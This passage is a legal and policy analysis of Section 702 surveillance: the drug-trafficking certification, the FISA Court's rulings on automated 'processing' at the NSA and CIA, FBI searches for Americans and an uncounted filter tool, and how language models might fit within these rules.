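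Under Certification D, the NSA may target any foreigner abroad who is likely to possess, receive or communicate information about the international production, distribution or financing of certain drugs, including illicit opioids and cocaine. The target does not need any tie to a foreign power, and in some of the examples the government gave the court, it expressly said the target had none.

The government's descriptions of likely targets are largely redacted, so this example is invented. A clerk at a foreign port books containers for a chemical supplier whose products sometimes end up in fentanyl. The clerk also exchanges messages all day with cousins in Houston. Because the bookings might help the United States stop a shipment, the clerk is a proper target, and the NSA would also collect the messages with the cousins.

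The court ruled on the certification on February 20, 2025. In a passage that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court quoted the following month, the court found it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages would not be foreign intelligence, and that many of those might concern Americans. It also expected this certification to produce more evidence of ordinary drug crime than the others do.

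Even so, the court accepted the targeting rules. Because only foreigners can be targets, it judged the rules by the standard for information about foreigners, not by the stricter "necessary" test for information about Americans. Information about a foreigner only has to "relate to" the country's ability to protect itself against the drug trade, and almost anything in the clerk's booking records would meet that standard.

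The court found the NSA's and CIA's rules on queries and minimization deficient because they did not spell out the stricter standard for Americans or explain how to apply it. The government replied that the rules included the standard by citing FISA's definition, and that staff knew it well. The court had accepted similar wording for the older certifications but rejected it here because Certification D could reach "more minor actors" in the drug trade and so bring in far more information that did not meet the standard.

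The rules on passing on evidence of crime also had a gap. For some drug offences, a senior official had to confirm in writing that an American's information involved significant quantities or more lethal drugs, and was necessary to protect against serious crime. This requirement did not apply to offences involving the drugs that the certification covered. The court suggested extending it to those drugs and writing the stricter standard into the rules, along with practical guidance.

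According to ODNI (2025), the government amended the procedures to address the court's comments and resubmitted them. The court approved the certification on April 9, 2025. ODNI described the original objections as "narrow grounds", which fairly describes the legal fault. The amendments concerned how staff search for, keep and share Americans' information. But the amount of irrelevant information the court expected the programme to collect depends mostly on who is targeted, and the court had already accepted the rules for choosing targets.

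The FBI may give the NSA and CIA technical help with the programme, but it does not receive the intercepts, and may not search the unminimized data, for its own investigations or analysis. These limits are a real barrier between foreign collection and domestic policing, but the NSA and CIA may still send the FBI and other law enforcement agencies evidence of drug offences by Americans. If one of the clerk's cousins wrote about selling pills in Houston, an FBI agent could not search the intercepts for the message, but the NSA could find it and pass it to the FBI.

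### Software that proposes targets

No public document shows that the NSA lets software choose its Section 702 targets. An analyst must explain each choice in writing, and the NSA must drop a selector if the messages it collects contain no foreign intelligence.

A language model could still do most of the preparation. It could search the messages already in the database, identify a broker in another country who exchanges messages with the port clerk and discusses the same chemicals, find the broker's email address and draft the written explanation. An analyst would then check the draft and approve it. The number of targets grew by 58,000 in 2025. If an analyst takes an hour to write each explanation by hand, that many would take about 29 working years. Checking and approving the model's drafts would take less than two and a half years at five minutes each.

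Each new target adds the messages of the people who correspond with that target. If one target in ten writes to a different American, as in the earlier illustration, surveillance of the 2025 targets would gather messages from about 35,000 Americans, and surveillance of a million targets would gather messages from 100,000. Drug traffickers who supply the American market probably have more contacts in the United States than most foreigners do. All of the million targets could be foreigners abroad, each with a proper written justification, and the ban on reverse targeting would not apply.

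The requirement for human judgment would slow this down, at least while reviewers read the drafts properly. Certification D makes their task harder, because they can fault an assessment only if it fails the "relates to" standard, which a great many port clerks and chemical brokers would meet. The same software could also shorten collection. It might flag within a week that one clerk's messages are all about football and family, when a busy analyst would take months to notice.

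### Better checks of location and nationality

Automated checks could find people who should never have been targeted or who no longer qualify as targets. The NSA must stop collecting without delay when a target enters the United States or turns out to be a U.S. person, and must report the case within five business days. Between September and November 2024 it missed that deadline 889 times, for about 231 targets, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In 828 of those cases, someone was using the account inside the United States, or the NSA could not resolve conflicting evidence about the target's location. In the other 61, the target was a U.S. person. The backlog followed the NSA's move to a new reporting system. The government said the backlog delayed the reports but not the end of collection.

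Software that reads messages as they arrive might catch some of these cases sooner by detecting a boarding pass for Chicago or a remark about applying for a passport. Nationality would be harder to determine than location, because people seldom mention their immigration status in emails.

A filter for domestic messages would also wrongly flag some foreign ones. The 2011 figures include up to 56,000 domestic messages among 26.5 million transactions. If each transaction is counted as one message, a filter that caught 90% of the domestic messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 50,000 domestic messages and 264,000 foreign ones. An agency would be reluctant to delete five foreign messages for every domestic one. It could accept the filter more easily if flagged messages went into a restricted store, as the riskiest bundles did after 2011.

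Such a filter would also change what the law requires. In 2011 the NSA escaped the ban on domestic collection because its equipment could not identify a domestic message while copying it. If the equipment could, the agency would "know" the message was domestic when acquiring it, and the acquisition would be illegal. The agency therefore has a reason to run the check after collection, when it only has to destroy a domestic message once someone recognises it. Congress or the court could prevent this by requiring the check at the point of collection wherever it is technically possible.

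Checking the targets' location or nationality would not remove the Houston cousins' messages or the wedding email from Chicago, because the targets in both cases are foreigners abroad.

### The tests applied to collection

Some rules, such as the limits on how long the NSA may keep an American's message, protect it whether a person or a program reads it. The duty to destroy domestic messages gives less protection when software reads them, because it can score or summarise a message without anyone recognising that it is domestic. The separation of bundles after 2011 worked better because it applied to whole types of data before an analyst opened them.

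No law limits how many Americans' messages may be collected through foreign targets. The end of "about" collection stopped one way of gathering them, but the number of targets has almost quadrupled since 2013, and in 2024 Congress made many more people eligible as targets by adding one clause to a definition.

An outside reviewer can examine the choice of each target because it has a written explanation, but there is no comparable record of the effect on Americans. Before the hand count in 2011, the government had maintained that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream data. That may well have been true, because nobody had looked for one. The FISA Court learned about the bundles only because the government disclosed them, three years after the first approval. The court noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to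 a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme.

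## The FISA Court's rulings on automated processing at the NSA and CIA

The wedding email from Chicago can stay in an NSA database for five years or longer, and software can work on it the whole time. In April 2023, the FISA Court considered whether the rules on queries apply to that work, after the NSA asked it to approve a new definition of "processing". A year later, the court used the same reasoning to approve a tool at the CIA. These are the published rulings that come closest to deciding what a language model may do with intercepts.

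### The NSA's definition of processing

Under the NSA's 2023 rules, processing includes any step needed to make intercepted data intelligible, such as decoding it. It also includes any "machine-initiated action" meant to "identify, curate, label, or organize" the data. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains that the agency then excluded processing from its definition of a query, which otherwise covers any use of terms to retrieve information from the intercepts.

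The definition of processing excludes any action that "presents information for human inspection." It also excludes any action in which a machine, without human inspection, "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for an investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

Anything else that fits the definition is exempt from the rules on queries. Nobody has to state a foreign-intelligence purpose for it or write down the facts that justify it. It also isn't entered in the record of search terms that identify Americans, even if, for instance, software groups stored messages by phone number and some of the numbers belong to Americans. The minimization rules on keeping, masking and sharing messages still apply.

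ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023) presented the change as a clarification. It described processing as converting or organising data "prior to an analyst conducting a query", and pointed out that analysts often cannot search the data until software has done this, which is true of any large database. But the NSA's definition does not limit processing to the period before a query, so software can go on labelling old messages long after analysts have begun to search them. FISA also contains no exemption for processing, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* warns that agencies may analyse intelligence outside the statute's limits. The amendment applied only to the NSA, according to Georgetown Law's *Document Links*, an online collection of surveillance documents. The FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center kept their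 existing rules.

The phrase "machine-initiated" could matter as much as the exceptions. Software that labels every message on arrival starts without anyone asking it to. If an analyst tells it to label every stored message by whether the author supports a protest, a person has started the work, and the exemption arguably does not cover it. An engineer would get much the same result by adding that label to the standard list for incoming messages, and the software would still start on its own.

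### The dispute over intent and human readers

The government told the court that a search is a query under FISA only if the searcher intends to get Americans' messages and a human will read the results. The statute gives some support to the intent requirement, since it defines a query as using terms to retrieve communications "of or concerning United States persons", but it does not mention a human reader. Normally only the government appears before the FISA Court, so the court can appoint an outside adviser to test the government's arguments. In this case the adviser disagreed with the government.

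The court left the question of intent open. If the government is right, an analyst who is not looking for Americans can type "who is organising the protest?" and read the answers without making a query under the statute. The NSA's rules prevent that result for now, because they define a query as retrieving any Section 702 information, regardless of who wrote it. But the NSA could propose a narrower definition when it next submits its rules, and the court has not said that FISA forbids one.

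The court did address the role of the human reader, and it found the government's interpretation and its supporting analogy to valet parking unpersuasive. The analogy is limited because a database can pass what it finds to another program, which can act on it without anyone watching. It still has some appeal, since a valet who moves a car to another level of the garage has not retrieved it for anyone.

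The court gave the example of an algorithm that might add an American to a no-fly list without human involvement. If the definition of a query required a human reader, no query would have taken place, even though the American could not board a plane.

The court could reject the government's reading and still approve the rules because the NSA's exceptions already covered the no-fly case. Adding someone to the list would be an affirmative use of the information, so it would not count as processing. For everything that did count as processing, the court reasoned that retrieval is the essential part of a query, and it treated the sequence from search term to returned result as a single action. In its view, privacy concerns arise when that action reveals or uses information about an American, and software that only turns raw data into "queryable forms" does neither.

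The court also found the rules reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. It weighed the intrusion on privacy against the government's interest in foreign intelligence, and judged that interest to be strong and processing to be much less intrusive than human review. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* points out that the court did not explain why processing is less intrusive. The court also did not decide whether a query run entirely by a machine would be reasonable, since it had approved no such queries.

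### Smaller datasets at the NSA

The court applied this reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from a larger pool of unminimized data. The court found that the system made no queries, because the system neither showed information to anyone nor used it. Analysts still had to submit an ordinary query to get information from the smaller datasets. The court added that these datasets were less likely than the full pool to contain information about Americans.

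That finding may well be right about the system in question, but it would not hold for every system that fits the NSA's definition. In the earlier example, 200,000 of 10 million messages involve Americans. Software that fits the definition could select 500,000 of those messages for their relevance to either a foreign army's supply problems or U.S. embassies. Perhaps 0.5% of the supply messages, or 2,500, would involve Americans, while the share for the embassy messages might be 8%, or 40,000. Both datasets would contain fewer messages involving Americans than the full pool, but the share in the embassy dataset would be four times as large as in the pool.

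The selection also affects what analysts find. If they search only the embassy dataset, they will never see the messages that the software left out, and they will see more of the people it put in. The court answered that nobody sees anyone until an analyst submits a query. That is correct, but the analyst's written justification covers the query and not the software's earlier selection.

### The tool at the CIA

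In April 2024 the court considered a CIA system that mines and processes Section 702 data as soon as it arrives. An analyst has to switch the system on when submitting a query, and it returns only information related to the query's terms. The government redacted most of the details. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*, the system was meant to help CIA staff get through large amounts of material faster.

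The CIA's rules, unlike the NSA's, had no separate category for processing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's list of documents, the querying rules before the court dated from September 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. The court still approved the tool, reasoning that the tool would have counted as processing at the NSA and that it retrieved nothing until an analyst submitted a proper query.

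ODNI (2024) summarised the ruling cautiously, writing that the court found the tool "likely to be implemented" lawfully. The wording suggests that the court was at least partly judging a plan rather than a record of how analysts had used the tool.

The limit to information "related to" the query's terms is also weaker if the tool searches by meaning instead of by keyword. Anyone can check whether a message contains a keyword, but whether it counts as related in meaning depends on the score the agency requires. If that threshold is low enough, the Chicago woman's remark about a trade delegation is related to a question about sanctions, export controls or many other State Department matters.

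### Five things a language model might do

The public versions of the two opinions do not say that either tool is a language model. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that the tools probably use such models, partly from leaked NSA slides that the Guardian published in 2013 and an oversight report from 2020. Because these sources are that old, they reveal little about language models, though they show that the NSA had powerful search engines. The definition of processing, however, depends on what software does, not how it works, so it can apply to a language model whether or not the NSA had one in mind.

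Embedding is the easiest case. A model turns each message into a list of numbers so that software can search by meaning. This counts as processing on almost any reading, because it organises the data without showing it to anyone or acting on it.

The definition explicitly mentions labelling. Suppose the woman in Chicago wrote that she was going to murder the caterer, and a model labelled her email "threatening". If the label stays in the database until an analyst's query returns the email, applying it is processing. If the label automatically puts her on a watchlist, the software has made affirmative use of the information, and the exemption no longer applies. The label is harder to classify if it leads the NSA to keep the email longer, or triggers another program to examine everything else she sent to the journalist. That program could be doing intelligence analysis without a human reader,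 but the definition contains no test for when a label becomes a use.

Whether ranking is a query depends on what prompts it. When an analyst types a question, ranking the results is part of the analyst's query, because the court treats everything from the term to the result as one action. But a model could rank the day's new messages overnight and show an analyst the twenty most urgent in the morning. That would present information for human inspection, so it would not be processing. It might not be a query either, because a query requires someone or something to use a term to retrieve information, and the model may only have scored whatever came in. The NSA could argue that a standing instruction to find urgent messages is not a term, and a judge could reply that it functions as one. The published rulings do not settle this.

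A summary written for an analyst is meant for human inspection, so the exemption does not cover it. If it summarises the results of the analyst's own search, that search was the query and the analyst has already justified it. A daily digest of new messages from a hundred targets is as hard to classify as the overnight ranking, because in both cases the software might bring an American to the analyst's attention without anyone having recorded a reason for looking.

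The follow-up search is the clearest query of the five. In the earlier protest example, an agent found a message about a fountain and then searched for the sender's phone number. The number is a search term that the agent uses to retrieve messages. The search is still a query if the agent shows no one the results and uses them only to plan its next search, because that is an affirmative use for intelligence analysis. It therefore needs a written justification beforehand. If the NSA knows that the number belongs to an American, the search also needs the extra approval for U.S.-person terms.

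*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that today's AI cannot meet these requirements, because it would have to justify a search before it had seen any protected information, and that a person must therefore start every query. This seems too strong, since analysts often base a second search on the results of the first, and an agent could give the same sort of reason in writing. The harder problem is knowing whether the reason a model writes down is why it ran the search, because language models easily produce plausible reasons.

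The requirement for a human analyst is also vulnerable. According to the same account, it comes from the rule that every query must be justified in advance, and the court did not find that people make better or more accountable decisions than machines. If an agency persuaded the court that software could write adequate justifications, much of the legal case for the requirement would disappear.

An AI agent might run 500 follow-up searches in a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 42 hours. The agency would be under pressure to avoid most of that work, which it could do by having software map in advance which phone numbers are in contact with each other. This would probably count as processing, because it organises the data. The sender's contacts could then appear in the answer to the analyst's original question, and the log would show only one query about a protest.

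### Whether a machine can invade privacy

Both rulings assume that software can go through an American's messages without much intrusion, provided that nobody sees or uses the result. Most legal scholars agree that a computer cannot invade privacy on its own, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*. Some think the harm requires a person to learn something private, while others think it is enough for the machine's actions to have effects that people can observe.

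The law professor Orin Kerr argues that the Supreme Court's decisions support the importance of human observation. Kerr says a court should look at a database search as a whole, from query to output, and ask when it exposed private information to a person. Kerr excludes AI searches, however, out of concern that nobody can see how the software arrives at its results.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* extends the theory to AI by testing whether information has become observable outside the automated system, even if no person took part in releasing it. This version can explain the no-fly example, because others can see the American's name on the list even though the algorithm works alone. Information that stays inside the system is "inert", however thoroughly the software has analysed it. A court can therefore concentrate on the model's inputs and outputs without needing to understand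 its inner workings.

The theory fits some everyday intuitions. A spam filter scans every email its users receive, yet few of them feel that anyone is reading their mail. The theory also gives agencies and judges a line they can apply without deciding whether a language model understands what it processes.

But a spam filter sorts mail for the person who receives it, while an intelligence agency's software sorts messages to help the agency decide whom to examine. Suppose a model scores the 200,000 messages that involve Americans and labels 200 of them threatening, and an analyst opens only those. Under the observability theory, only those 200 messages have lost their privacy. Yet if the model is reasonably accurate, the analyst has learned nearly as much about threats as someone who had read all 200,000, and the model had to go through the unlabelled messages to find the labelled ones.

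If a contractor did the model's job, reading all 200,000 messages in a locked room and passing 200 to the analyst, few people would say that only those 200 messages were no longer private. A defender of the theory can answer that the contractor might recognise a neighbour or remember an embarrassing detail for years, while software that keeps nothing will do neither. That difference is real, but it would be smaller if the agency also trained the model on the messages, as Unit 8200 did, because the model might then retain some of their contents.

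The court's own reasoning makes the difference harder to rely on. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the court thought it irrelevant whether a human analyst or an algorithm inspects the information that a query retrieves. If an algorithm can inspect a message after retrieval, it is unclear why it cannot inspect one before. Software can list every email containing the word "murder" without interpreting any of them, but a model that decides whether the woman in Chicago really means to harm the caterer is doing part of an analyst's job.

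Kerr's idea of judging the search as a whole offers an answer to this objection. Once an analyst opens the woman's email, a court could examine everything that led to it, including the label, the model's instructions, her score, and how often the model mistakes jokes for threats. This is compatible with the observability theory, because *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* treats observability as the point at which legal scrutiny begins, not as proof that a search was reasonable. But a court can examine the label only if the agency has kept a record of it, and the rules on queries do not require a record of processing. The objection is therefore stronger against the NSA's exemption than against the theory behind it.

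The theory has more difficulty accounting for people who change what they write because they expect software to score it. A source who stops emailing a journalist in London has lost something even if the source's earlier messages never leave the database. A court might treat that loss as a harm to free speech rather than privacy, but the rules on processing do not address it as either.

### How automation could protect Americans

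The FISA Court thought that processing might even increase privacy. An analyst who searches one of the NSA's smaller datasets, with fewer Americans in it, will open fewer of their messages by accident. Better ranking can do the same, since an analyst who finds the answer in the first ten results has no reason to read the rest.

A model that identifies and deletes Americans' irrelevant messages would seem to fit the NSA's definition of processing, because it would show nothing to an analyst and would not be used to investigate, analyse or prevent anything. The agency would then not need to justify each deletion as a query. Suppose that 190,000 of the 200,000 messages involving Americans have no intelligence value. Software that correctly marked 90% of those for deletion and wrongly marked 1% of the other 10,000 would delete 171,000 irrelevant messages and 100 useful ones.

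Any agency would worry about the 100. It could reduce the risk by moving the marked messages out of analysts' reach for a few months and having staff check a sample before deletion. It could also fairly argue that nobody can be sure what will matter later, since a name that means nothing today might turn up in an investigation next year. But staff must already delete an American's information once they can tell that it is clearly irrelevant. If software can identify such information on the day it arrives, waiting five years to delete it becomes harder to defend. An agency that trusts a model's labels enough to send messages to analysts would also struggle to argue that the labels are too unreliable for deleting any.

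Agencies can also use software to monitor analysts' searches. According to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*, the FBI adopted an automated process to look for potentially illegal searches, combined with daily review by attorneys. A simpler software change may have had more effect, as the court credited a roughly 50% fall in the FBI's queries to changes such as making users actively choose to search unminimized Section 702 data. The CIA's tool also has to be switched on for each query, but this may not discourage its use because the tool makes searching more powerful.

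Auditors could test a labelling model in ways that they cannot test a person. They could give it invented messages and see which ones it marked as threatening, or change a sender's apparent nationality and see whether the label changed. If the agency had saved the version it used in March, they could run it again in December on the same emails. But these tests would require access to the model and its instructions, and an audit of query logs would provide neither.

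### Processing and the three tests

The rules on keeping and sharing an American's messages apply while software processes them, but the rules on queries apply only when the software shows someone a result or uses it. That difference would grow if courts required a warrant to search for an American by name, as the federal district court did in the case described in the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. An agency would then need a judge's approval to search for the woman in Chicago, but not to have a model label every message she had sent to the journalist.

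The definition does not limit how many Americans' messages software may process. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court acknowledged in its 2024 opinion approving the CIA's tool that Section 702 probably brings in a great deal of private information about Americans. The court relied on safeguards that apply after collection, and the safeguards for processing do not depend on how many people are involved.

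Outside review mostly happens before an agency uses a tool. The court reviews the government's description of the tool's design, and in 2024 it approved the whole yearly submission, including the CIA's tool, within 30 days of receiving it. Once a tool is in use, auditors can check analysts' queries, but the rules on queries don't require a record of what the software labelled, ranked or left out.

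The court can revisit the subject at its yearly reviews and has done so at least once. On March 17, 2026, it renewed the Section 702 programme, but the judge raised concerns about tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to filter raw data, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The following month, Nextgov's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had decided to appeal. The ruling may have narrowed what counts as processing, but the government has not published it. The American Prospect (2026) reported that opinions containing significant legal interpretations must become public within 180 days, which would have been by September 13 for this ruling. On November 24, the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion.

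## The FBI's searches for Americans and the filter tool that escaped the count

The FBI can search the unminimized messages of only about 3% of Section 702 targets, those connected with its own national security investigations, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). But the FBI can arrest people in the United States, so an FBI search may have more immediate consequences for an American than the same search at the NSA. Most publicly known abuses of U.S.-person queries also happened at the FBI.

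For years, an FBI search needed a proper purpose, could not be overly broad, and had to have a reasonable basis to expect foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The last requirement caused most of the problems. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that FBI staff had broken these rules so often that it could not approve them as the FBI was applying them. The court partly blamed confusion over what made a search "reasonably likely" to find such information. The FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers review FBI searches, had no shared understanding of the phrase.

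### Who the FBI searched for

In March 2017 the FBI ran searches with 70,000 identifiers "associated with" people who had access to its buildings and computer systems. Its general counsel's office had advised against this, according to Just Security's *The FISA Court's Section 702 Opinions, Part II*. The choice of people suggests the FBI was looking for spies in its own ranks. Looking for spies is a proper task for the FBI, but access to its buildings and systems is no reason to expect that someone's messages contain foreign intelligence.

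The court's April 2022 opinion, which the government published in May 2023, describes many later searches and how the FBI defended them. Between late 2016 and early 2020, FBI staff searched for people named in local police reports on homicides, including victims, relatives and witnesses. The FBI argued that a search for a victim was reasonably likely to find evidence of a crime simply because someone had killed that person.

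In June 2020 the FBI ran searches on 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. Staff wanted to know whether the FBI had "any counter-terrorism derogatory information" about them, but knew of no link between any of them and terrorism. The FBI argued that people under arrest had probably committed an offence, so a search might find evidence of one. It also cited information about a possible foreign connection to the protests, although the person who ran the searches had not relied on it.

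After the attack on the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021, one analyst ran thousands of names through FBI systems and searched the raw FISA data for 13 suspects. She said she wanted to find out whether they had foreign ties, but could not remember why she had searched the raw data. An officer who searched for a man suspected of assaulting a federal officer could not remember why either. Colleagues in the field office said the FBI regarded "the situation in general" as a threat to national security.

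Another analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying that a foreign government was trying to influence the campaign. The Justice Department's lawyers found that only eight of the identifiers used in the search had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities.

The FBI also searched for the names of elected officials. According to the court's April 2023 opinion, an analyst searched for the last names of a U.S. senator and a state senator in June 2022. The analyst had information that a foreign intelligence service was targeting them, but the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the searches did not meet the standard. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, said in March 2023 that he believed an FBI analyst had searched for his name several times.

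Some of these explanations are better than others. If a foreign service is targeting a senator, the FBI has good reason to look into it. The argument about homicide victims is much weaker, because it would allow the FBI to search foreign intelligence for any crime victim. In several cases, FBI managers defended searches that the Justice Department had already judged improper. The problem was therefore partly a disagreement about the rule, which better training alone would not have solved.

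### One decision, thousands of searches

FBI auditors examined more than 2,000 searches from the year ending in March 2021, and the Justice Department's lawyers initially judged 286 of them improper. Further checks brought the known total of improper searches to more than 278,000. This figure covers searches of all the FBI's raw FISA data, including data from individual court orders, so it is unclear how many of them reached Section 702 data.

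The 278,000 improper searches came from a smaller number of decisions, because the FBI's systems let staff run batch jobs. A user submits a list of names, phone numbers or email addresses, and the software searches for each one. Each item counts as a separate query. The analyst who searched for the campaign's donors made one decision, that foreign interest in the campaign justified searching for everyone who had given it money, and the software then ran more than 19,000 queries.

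If the analyst had typed the 19,000 names one by one, they might have noticed that nothing connected most of these people with a foreign government. The law did not limit the length of the list. The time needed to type so many names would have deterred most analysts, but the software removed that obstacle.

Batch jobs can repeat record-keeping errors as well as errors in judgment. Users had marked two jobs containing about 68,000 search terms as involving no Americans, although many of the terms belonged to Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also described a user who always recorded searches as not involving Americans, even when the search terms belonged to local businesses and mosques.

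Batch jobs also have good uses. ODNI attributed about 1.9 million search terms in early 2021 to an effort to identify possible victims of foreign hackers attacking critical infrastructure. A company under attack would probably want the FBI to find its name in the hackers' messages and warn it.

### From three million searches to 7,413

The court's figures for the four quarters from December 2020 to November 2021 add up to more than 3.2 million U.S.-person queries. In its report on 2022, ODNI began counting each distinct search term once, however many times FBI staff had used it. The new method gives lower totals, but the difference is small compared with the year-to-year fall.

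| Year | Counting every search | Counting each term once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 3.2 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

Much of the early drop in searches followed a change to a default setting. Until June 2021, the FBI's main search system included raw FISA data in every search unless the user excluded it, and some users searched the data unintentionally. After the change, users had to choose to include it. The number of searches fell from more than a million between March and May 2021 to about 160,000 in the next three months, and then to about 80,000. The court could see no other explanation for the drop, though the end of the large batches of searches about hackers may have contributed to the earlier part.

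The FBI also began requiring an attorney's approval for any batch job of 100 or more queries. That autumn, it stopped letting staff pick a broad reason for a search from a menu. Before they could read the results of a search for an American, they had to write down the specific facts that justified it. The FBI issued new guidance explaining that every name in a batch had to meet the standard on its own.

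The 2024 reauthorization act wrote some of these changes into law and added others. A supervisor or attorney must now normally approve each search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department must audit every one within 180 days. The act also banned searches meant only to find evidence of crime, except to deal with a threat to someone's life or to meet the government's obligations in litigation. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the FBI reported 153 approved batch jobs between March and November 2022 and 13 in the same months of 2024.

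The oversight board's staff concluded that the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches. Officials also told them that FBI employees were avoiding searches because of the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear that a mistake would damage their careers. If so, the FBI may not be running some searches that would reveal a threat. The count doesn't show whether the searches agents gave up were pointless or useful.

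The FBI's most sensitive searches concern political, media and religious organisations or people prominent in them. These rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, or from about 4% to about 11% of all searches for Americans. Agents may be labelling such searches more carefully, or investigating more foreign attempts to influence these groups, so the increase doesn't show that the FBI is again searching for critics of the government. But Congress worried most about this category when it passed FISA, and its growth deserves an explanation.

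Language models could undo some of what the written reasons achieved. At two minutes each, an analyst would need about 16 working weeks to write 19,000 justifications. A model could write them in an afternoon, each with a different name and plausible facts. The rule would still require approval for each search, but supervisors would have to read 19,000 reasons that look much better than the old menu choices and may be no more accurate.

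### What a 98.9% compliance rate leaves out

In March 2026 the intelligence agencies' fact sheets put the FBI's compliance rate for searches of Americans at 98.9%. The Justice Department's inspector general found a rate of 98.6% in a review published in October 2025, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. The oversight board's staff give a rate of 98.5% for April to November 2024.

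The court's own figures are similar. In reviews of 17 FBI field divisions, the Justice Department found that 171 of 19,364 searches, or 0.9%, failed to meet the standard. It also found 31 failures among the first 4,732 searches it audited under the 2024 act. If the 98.9% rate applied to the 2025 total, about 80 searches would have broken the rules, far fewer than the 278,000 the government had reported three years earlier.

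The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board quotes the inspector general as concluding that the FBI "is no longer engaging in the widespread noncompliant querying". But the inspector general would not say that the problem was "entirely in the past".

The average compliance rate can be high even when one office does badly. In one of the 17 divisions, 46 of 396 searches (11.6%) failed to meet the standard. A large batch of improper searches may also barely lower the rate if the total is high enough. In 2021, a batch of 19,000 donors would have made up about 0.6% of the year's searches, so the FBI could have run it and still reported a compliance rate above 99%.

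The audits under the 2024 act also start from searches that the user has marked as involving an American. For the autumn of 2024, the FBI reported 2,275 such searches, along with 56 that staff had wrongly marked as not involving an American. More than half of those 56 were searches for material that prosecutors might have to disclose in criminal cases. Staff more often wrongly marked searches as involving an American, in some cases deliberately while testing a system. The court still thought the FBI needed to keep more accurate records.

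None of these figures can include a search that the system did not record as a search at all.

### A click that ran a search

The FBI's advanced filter function was part of a system for viewing intercepts. The government has redacted the system's name. A user could choose an FBI case file or a target's account from a drop-down menu or a search bar. The software then listed the "participants", the people who had been in contact with the target. The drop-down version also showed how often each person appeared. The user could select a participant and read that person's messages.

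If the journalist in London had been part of an FBI investigation, an agent could have opened the journalist's account and seen the woman in Chicago on the list, perhaps with 14 messages beside her address. One click would have brought up the wedding email. The agent would not have typed anything or needed to know beforehand that she existed.

When a user selected a participant in the filter tool, the software sent a new query to the raw data with that person's account as the search term. Clicking on the woman's name was therefore legally the same as typing her address, though it looked like sorting results already on the screen. The government was already investigating whether the tool only sorted existing results when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered further reports on the question in September 2024. The Justice Department reported in February 2025 that the tool did more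 than that.

An agent who typed an American's address into a search had to give written reasons, get approval and record that the term identified an American. The filter apparently required none of this. The Justice Department could not tell whether past searches had complied because it had no access to historical data on them, and was still asking the FBI what records existed. The FBI had switched the filter off by March 10, 2025, at the department's direction, and promised to notify the court before using it again. The FBI later turned on a rebuilt version, according to VPNLab.io.

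The number of missing searches is unknown, but it would not take many users to change the totals. Suppose 100 agents had each clicked on two Americans a week during 2024. They would have run 10,400 searches, nearly twice the 5,518 in the official count. If N is the number of recorded searches, c the share of them that complied and U the number of unrecorded searches, none of which complied, the true compliance rate would be:

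(c × N) / (N + U)

With c at 98.5%, N at 5,518 and U at 10,400, the rate is about 34%. The number of agents is invented, and many of their clicks might have been justified. But the official rate would have been 98.5% whether U was zero or 10,400.

No public evidence shows that agents used the filter to avoid paperwork, but they had a reason to prefer it. The FBI was making ordinary searches slower and riskier for them while the filter remained available. A fall in the official count could therefore mean fewer searches or more use of the filter, which was not counted.

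### Why an ordinary filter matters for AI

The filter was ordinary database software, and nothing in the court's description suggests that it used AI. It is still the closest public precedent for triage, the automated scoring of intercepts to decide which ones an analyst sees. Both present users with people they had not thought of and make those people's messages easy to read.

The precedent supports the view that existing law can cope with AI. The Justice Department looked at what the software did with the person's account rather than whether anyone had typed it in. The same reasoning supports treating an AI agent's follow-up searches as queries. It would also cover a language model that suggests five people of interest and retrieves all their messages when the analyst clicks on one.

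It doesn't clearly cover ranking done before the agent clicks. The FBI's filter listed everyone who had been in contact with the target, and the agent chose among them. A language model could put the woman in Chicago at the top of a list because her email mentions a trade delegation, without using her address as a search term. The model would do more of the choosing than the filter did, but less of the process could be classified as a query.

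Auditors would also find it harder to establish what had happened. The Justice Department could settle the question about the filter by finding the participant's account among the search terms. A model's ranking of messages leaves no comparable search term, so an auditor would need the model, its instructions and the list it produced.

The FBI also had trouble with automatic alerts, which labeled intercepts without a request each time. The court thought the alerts might have involved queries. The labels could also qualify a message for longer storage, because the FBI's deletion software treated anything labeled as reviewed by a person. One alert was supposed to label empty items, but it sometimes labeled emails with no body text that still contained information about the sender and recipient.

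The FBI switched that alert off in October 2024. It could not work out how much it had kept too long, because it could not tell the software's labels from those added by people. The court thought this alert had probably done little harm. But if a language model had labelled the content of every message, the same lack of a record of who added each label would have made it impossible to tell which messages a person had judged worth keeping.

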